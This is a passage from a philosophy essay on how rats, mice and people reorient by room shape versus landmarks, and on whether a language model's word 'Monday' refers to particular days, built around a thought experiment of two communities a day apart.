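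Cheng's rats did show a slight preference for the correct place. Hermer and Spelke (1996) suggest in *Modularity and development* that this may have come from path integration, because Cheng had not fully disoriented the rats. When Margules and Gallistel disoriented rats more thoroughly in 1988, the rats searched the two places equally often. But when the top of the box was open and the rats could see the room, they usually went straight to the food.

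Hermer and Spelke ran a similar test with 16 university students. Each student watched the experimenter hide a ring of keys in one corner of a small rectangular room, turned round at least ten times with their eyes closed, and then looked for the keys. The room was either all white or had one blue wall. These are the numbers of students who first searched each corner:

| Trial | White: correct | White: opposite | White: other | Blue wall: correct | Blue wall: opposite |
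|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 16 | 0 |

When one wall was blue, the adults chose correctly almost every time. Young children in the same kind of room used the room's shape but not the wall's colour.

Rats sometimes respond to landmarks more than the early experiments suggested. In *Distinct and combined responses to environmental geometry and features* (2020), nine rats searched a rectangular arena whose corners also differed in pattern. The middle-ranked rat spent 36% of its search time at the correct corner, 24% at the opposite corner, 27% at the corner with a similar pattern but the wrong shape, and 13% at the remaining corner. So this rat combined shape and pattern, although neither guided it very reliably.

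Whether a landmark helps an animal can depend on the animal's earlier experience with it. Hermer and Spelke describe recordings from rats' place cells and from neurons that respond to the direction a rat is facing. If rats had learned an enclosure with one landmark while they were oriented, the landmark still controlled these neurons after experimenters disoriented the rats. If experimenters disoriented the rats before every visit, the neurons' activity in many rats was unrelated to the landmark, even though the landmark never moved. One interpretation is that a rat must first learn, with the help of path integration, that a landmark stays in place. Memory of earlier headings would then allow the landmark to control the neurons. Basnak, Kutschireiter and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal cue integration and learning in a neural representation of head direction*, found a similar effect of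 experience in flies. When two cues conflicted, the familiar cue influenced the bump more and guided the relearning of the unfamiliar one.

*Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* describes an earlier study that recorded place cells in the hippocampus of disoriented mice. In a rectangular chamber, the map formed by these cells took one of two orientations, half a turn apart. These orientations matched the symmetry of the chamber's shape, even though a landmark distinguished its two ends. The map's orientation predicted which corner the mouse would search.

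The same researchers then trained mice to tell two chambers apart by features other than shape. *Distinct neural mechanisms for heading retrieval and context recognition in the hippocampus* reports that the map still lined up with the shape of the chamber over several days and predicted where the mice dug. So an animal can use a feature to recognise a place without using it to work out which way it is facing.

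The shape of the room explains why disoriented animals search two corners and mostly ignore the others, but not why an animal chooses one of the two on a particular trial. The orientation of the animal's internal map explains that choice, and researchers can measure it only by comparing the active cells with the mouse's actual position. Supporters of the harmless view can accept the map's orientation as one more causal fact about the mouse. Critics who argue from error care that a reversed map could also explain why a mouse digs in the wrong place.

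Whether a reversed map is mistaken depends on what the animal's memory is about. The students saw the keys go behind one particular panel and stayed in the room, so their memory was of that panel. Those who went to the opposite corner of the white room were wrong about where they were, though they could not check until they looked behind the panel. The states that guided them represented one specific direction, rather than either of two opposite directions.

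The case of Cheng's rats is less clear. They dug in a second box, so none of the corners there was near the place where they had eaten. Only the brightness, textures and smells made one place in the second box correct, and the rats did not use these to orient themselves. On the historical view, a rat's memory could still be of one end of the first box. But if we consider only the relations that guided its search, the rat was looking for a place in a certain position relative to the long and short walls, and the second box had two such places.

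## Whether text connects a language model to the days it names

The students in the white room had seen where the keys were, but a language model trained only on text has had no such contact with Mondays. Its embedding table links the word "Monday" to a state inside the model, but something else would have to link the word to the day.

Williams discusses a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller in which two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the speakers. Its replies about coconuts may be sensible, but it has no way to connect the signal "coconut" to coconuts. Bender and Koller conclude that a model trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about.

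The octopus example is about whether a model's states represent anything outside language. Even if they do, that leaves open whether a given state represents Mondays or Tuesdays. We can test theories of what a state represents by imagining two models with the same weights in different surroundings.

### Two communities with the same text

Samoa and American Samoa lie on opposite sides of the International Date Line. Their clocks show the same time, but Samoa is a day ahead, so people in American Samoa call "Monday" the hours that people in Samoa call "Tuesday". Now imagine two communities that are a day apart in this way and have written exactly the same text:

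| Day | Name in the early community | Name in the late community |
|---|---|---|
| First | Monday | Sunday |
| Second | Tuesday | Monday |
| Third | Wednesday | Tuesday |

Engineers in each community train a network on this text in the same order, starting from the same random weights, so the two models end up with identical weights. Both print "Thursday" when asked for the day three days after Monday, but readers in the late community understand the word to mean the day that the early community calls Friday.

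The two communities' texts can be identical even if they treat the days differently. Both communities can write that offices close on Saturday and Sunday, as long as the late community's offices close a day later. Its markets, school timetables and football matches can also run a day later.

Natural events are harder to move by a day. The total solar eclipse of 8 April 2024 fell on a Monday. If both communities saw it, the early community would write that it happened on "Monday", and the late community would write "Sunday". One such sentence is enough to make their texts differ. The simplest solution is to put the late community on a second Earth, where everything happens a day later.

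With months, we can get quite close on a single Earth. Imagine a community in the southern hemisphere that calls July "January", August "February", and so on. Its "January" is cold and its "July" is warm, so words such as "ski" and "beach" occur with the same month names as in the north. Such words can be used to put the months in order, as Karkada and colleagues found, but not to determine which half of the actual year "winter" refers to in a text.

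Other facts reveal the exchange. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January and moves fastest then, so winter lasts about 89 days in the north and about 94 in the south. Only a northern almanac can correctly list winter as the shortest season. Outside the tropics, people facing the midday sun see it move from left to right in the north and from right to left in the south. The southern community could swap the words "left" and "right" to match, but would then have to write that most people are left-handed.

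A second Earth avoids these problems, but "Monday" may mean the same thing there. People in Samoa and American Samoa do not seem to disagree about its meaning. Both use it for the day after Sunday in the local calendar, and it applies to different hours in each place, as "noon" does. If a model's state represents only this position in the local week, the two models have the same content. They can differ only if the state represents the actual days that local people call Monday, and theories of content disagree about whether it does.

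### Predicting words and giving true answers

Williams's requirement that a correspondence help to explain success rules out chance matches. The distances between states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that match would not help to explain the frog's success. For the same reason, the early model's ring does not represent the late community's days, although it matches them perfectly.

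What counts as success depends on the task, and Williams argues that a model's training determines its task. In pre-training, engineers adjust the weights to make the actual next word more probable, whether or not the resulting sentence is true. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would correctly predict what people usually write, even though the answer was false.

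Samoa moved to the other side of the date line by skipping Friday 30 December 2011, so Saturday came straight after Thursday. A model whose training text did not mention the change would still predict "Friday" as the day after that Thursday, which would be a reasonable next-word prediction but a false answer about Samoa.

Developers often train models further on feedback from human raters, who compare answers and choose the better one. Williams argues that such training can give a model the task of answering truthfully, because raters can reject an answer for being false. Raters in the early community reward "Tuesday" for an event on an early Tuesday, while raters in the other community reward the same word for an event one day later. The two models receive identical feedback and keep identical weights, but their success now depends on different days.

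On Williams's account, the two models can differ in content after human feedback. If they have only learned to predict words, and do so using patterns among words, their states represent the same linguistic patterns. But Williams allows that even a model trained only on prediction might represent the world as an intermediate step. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might first represent the real capital and then change it to a likely mistake.

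Williams proposes an experiment to find out which structure a model uses. Researchers would adjust a layer's geometry to match either the real world or word statistics more closely, and see which adjustment improved performance more. The experiment requires cases where the two differ. For example, "Australia" probably occurs more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital.

Chen and colleagues did part of this in 2023 by moving activations for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' real coordinates, which made the models worse at naming the right countries. Williams notes that these models had been trained only to predict text, so the researchers should have scored their answers on how probable they were rather than how true. Chen and colleagues did not test the competing match with word statistics.

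Even the full experiment could not distinguish the early model from the late one. Any adjustment that brought the ring closer to the early community's week would bring it equally close to the late community's week, and performance would change by the same amount in both cases.

### Same weights, different histories

In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how a model's states could be about the world without depending on anyone's interpretation. The published version (2026) sets two conditions. The states must carry information about something through a causal connection, and a process of selection must have given them the function of carrying that information.

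They argue that models can meet the first condition indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can talk about it because they learned about it from others. A language model adds another link to this chain by learning from what people write. The early community's text about Monday was shaped by what happened on that community's Mondays, and the late community's text by what happened a day later.

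For the second condition, their main argument is similar to Williams's. If judges always prefer the more accurate of two answers, training favours internal states that help the model get the facts right. They also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training can be enough in limited domains. Their example is Othello-GPT, a model trained only to predict moves in records of Othello games. It developed states that track the contents of each square. When researchers changed one of these states from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board.

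Othello also allows an exact version of the two communities. Its opening position looks the same after a half turn of the board, and the rules do not depend on direction. If one community named the squares from the opposite corner, its records of games rotated by half a turn could therefore match the other community's records exactly. A model trained on those records would have the same weights in both communities, but its state for each named square would track a different physical square.

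Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss identical models with different histories. In one example, an untrained model happens to start with the weights of a fully trained one. They hold that its states represent nothing, because no process selected them for a function. In another, two models have the same weights, but one got them through training on human preferences and the other by luck during pre-training. On their account, states that get their content from preference training in the first model lack that content in the second.

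Their account therefore implies that the early and late models differ in content, at least after preference training. Both models have a full history of selection, but their histories connect the early model's states to early days and the late model's to late days.

### Words inherited from a community

Another way to connect a model to Mondays is through the people whose words it has learned. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen describe Luke, who has read a single sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with proving arithmetic incomplete, which Kurt Gödel did. When Luke repeats it, he says something false about Peano, not something true about Gödel. If ants happened to trace the same sentence in the sand, it would not be about anyone. Luke's sentence is about Peano because he learned the name from a community whose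 use of it goes back to Peano.

They also use Putnam's story of Twin Earth, where a liquid other than water fills the lakes and people call it "water". Before anyone discovers the liquids' chemistry, people on the two planets have no beliefs that distinguish them, but each group's word refers to the liquid on its own planet. The early and late communities are similar. If each model belongs to the community that wrote its training text, "Monday" refers to early Mondays when the early model prints it and to late Mondays when the late model does.

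Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have shown that language models belong to a speech community. Membership may require at least an implicit intention to use words as the community does, and they leave open whether models can have one. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that a speaker's intentions and other attitudes determine which interpretation of an expression is correct, and that models lack the necessary attitudes. On that view, neither model's "Monday" refers to any day, so the two uses of the word do not differ in reference.

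Mandelkern and Linzen's account is about printed words. Applying it to a ring of internal states requires assuming that each state represents whatever its word refers to. This seems reasonable for a state that leads directly to the word "Monday". It is less obvious when Llama-3.1-8B produces a state for 14 on the way to "February", since no month is called 14.

Real training text also comes from many communities. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that this may make the reference of a model's words indeterminate, though they think the same happens to a lesser extent with people. Suppose a single model learned from equal amounts of text from the early and late communities. Half of what it learned about "Monday" would trace back to the early community's Mondays and half to its Tuesdays. If the history supported both readings equally, the dependence argument would imply that neither was right. The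 word would still have only two candidate days, because nothing in its history would connect it to the other five.

### Whether structure can be enough

Williams cites Anders Søgaard as answering the octopus argument by appealing to structural correspondence. *Structural Similarities Between Language Models and Neural Response Measurements* (Li, Karamolegkou and colleagues, 2023), which Søgaard co-wrote, defends this approach. The researchers compared the geometry of words in language models with brain scans of people reading or listening to stories. They fitted a map from scans to model states on about 950 examples and tested it on other words. For up to about a quarter of the scans, the right word was among the ten nearest to the mapped scan, while guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time in the larger vocabulary. Larger models matched the scans better.

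They answer Newman's objection by specifying the relation in advance as nearness between words, and they argue that similarity can ground content when the system uses such relations. But the experiment used labelled pairs of scans and words to fit the map, so it did not test whether structure alone could identify the words.

If structure is enough for content, the early and late models must have the same content, because all the relations among their states are identical and each ring matches its own community's week equally well. Brain scans would not distinguish the models either, since a late reader's brain would respond to "Monday" exactly as the corresponding early reader's does. A defender of Søgaard's approach can accept this and say that the states represent only positions in the local week.

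An older experiment suggests that a model with the right structure may need few examples to connect that structure to a new domain. Patel and Pavlick tested whether models trained only on text could learn to use words for directions and colours in simple worlds (*Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, 2022). According to AI-Scholar, a website that summarises AI research, a prompt gave the model 20 examples of direction words. Some tests kept the usual meanings of the directions, some rotated the whole world, and others paired words with directions at random.

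GPT-3, the largest model tested, reached an accuracy of about 0.45 in both the ordinary and the rotated worlds, and did worse in the random one. So it could use rotated directions about as well as the usual ones, as long as the relations among them stayed the same. The other models almost completely failed. In the colour tests, models had to match words such as "cyan" to numerical colour coordinates. Patel and Pavlick report that GPT-3 also handled some concepts that were not among its examples, and suggest that text may provide enough structure for researchers to connect a model to the world with little further data.

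GPT-3 dates from 2020 and its accuracy was low, so the result is better evidence of what structure made possible then than of what current models can do. The result also concerns examples that supply new anchors. No such examples distinguish the early and late models, because every sentence in their training and prompts is the same for both.

Many newer systems also process images or control robots. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a system's ability to represent the world depends on whether training selects states because they help the system act successfully. They think this happens in robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, but they argue that neither cameras nor a robotic body is enough.

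A robot that had learned to put out the bins on the right day could meet this condition. But if the early and late communities each trained such a robot, the two robots would still have identical weights, because their cameras would record the same scenes a day apart. People in the two communities would have matching brains for the same reason. So identical systems could differ in content even if they were not trained on text.

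### What the difference would explain

Because the early and late models have the same weights, any intervention has the same results in both, including damage that causes wrong answers. So even if Williams, Coelho Mollo and Millière, or Mandelkern and Linzen are right that the models' states or words can differ in what they represent, that difference does not change the explanation of how either model computes.

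Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly separate content from impressive performance in their reply to Jumbly Grindrod, who finds it odd that a small amount of extra training could decide whether a model's states have content. But they write on the blog that a good theory of content should explain error and help us predict the effects of interventions. The difference between early and late days could help only to explain error.

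Suppose someone from the late community visits the early one and asks the early model when an exhibition there opens. The model correctly prints "Tuesday". The visitor goes on the day people at home call Tuesday, which the early community calls Wednesday, and misses the opening. To explain why, we have to mention which community's Tuesday the answer was about. A traveller between Samoa and American Samoa could miss a flight in the same way.

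Suppose engineers move the early model to the late community and use it to answer local questions. It has the same weights as the late model, so users who ask about local exhibitions arrive on time. But if the model's past still determines its content, its "Tuesday" stands for early Tuesdays, and its answers are false even though everyone who relies on them succeeds.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could answer that even a little further training in the new community would begin to give the states new functions. Mandelkern and Linzen could say that the model joins the late community once people there start using it. Either change could happen without altering any weights. Until then, the model's inherited content would not explain why its users arrive on the right day, because they do so by reading "Tuesday" according to their own calendar.
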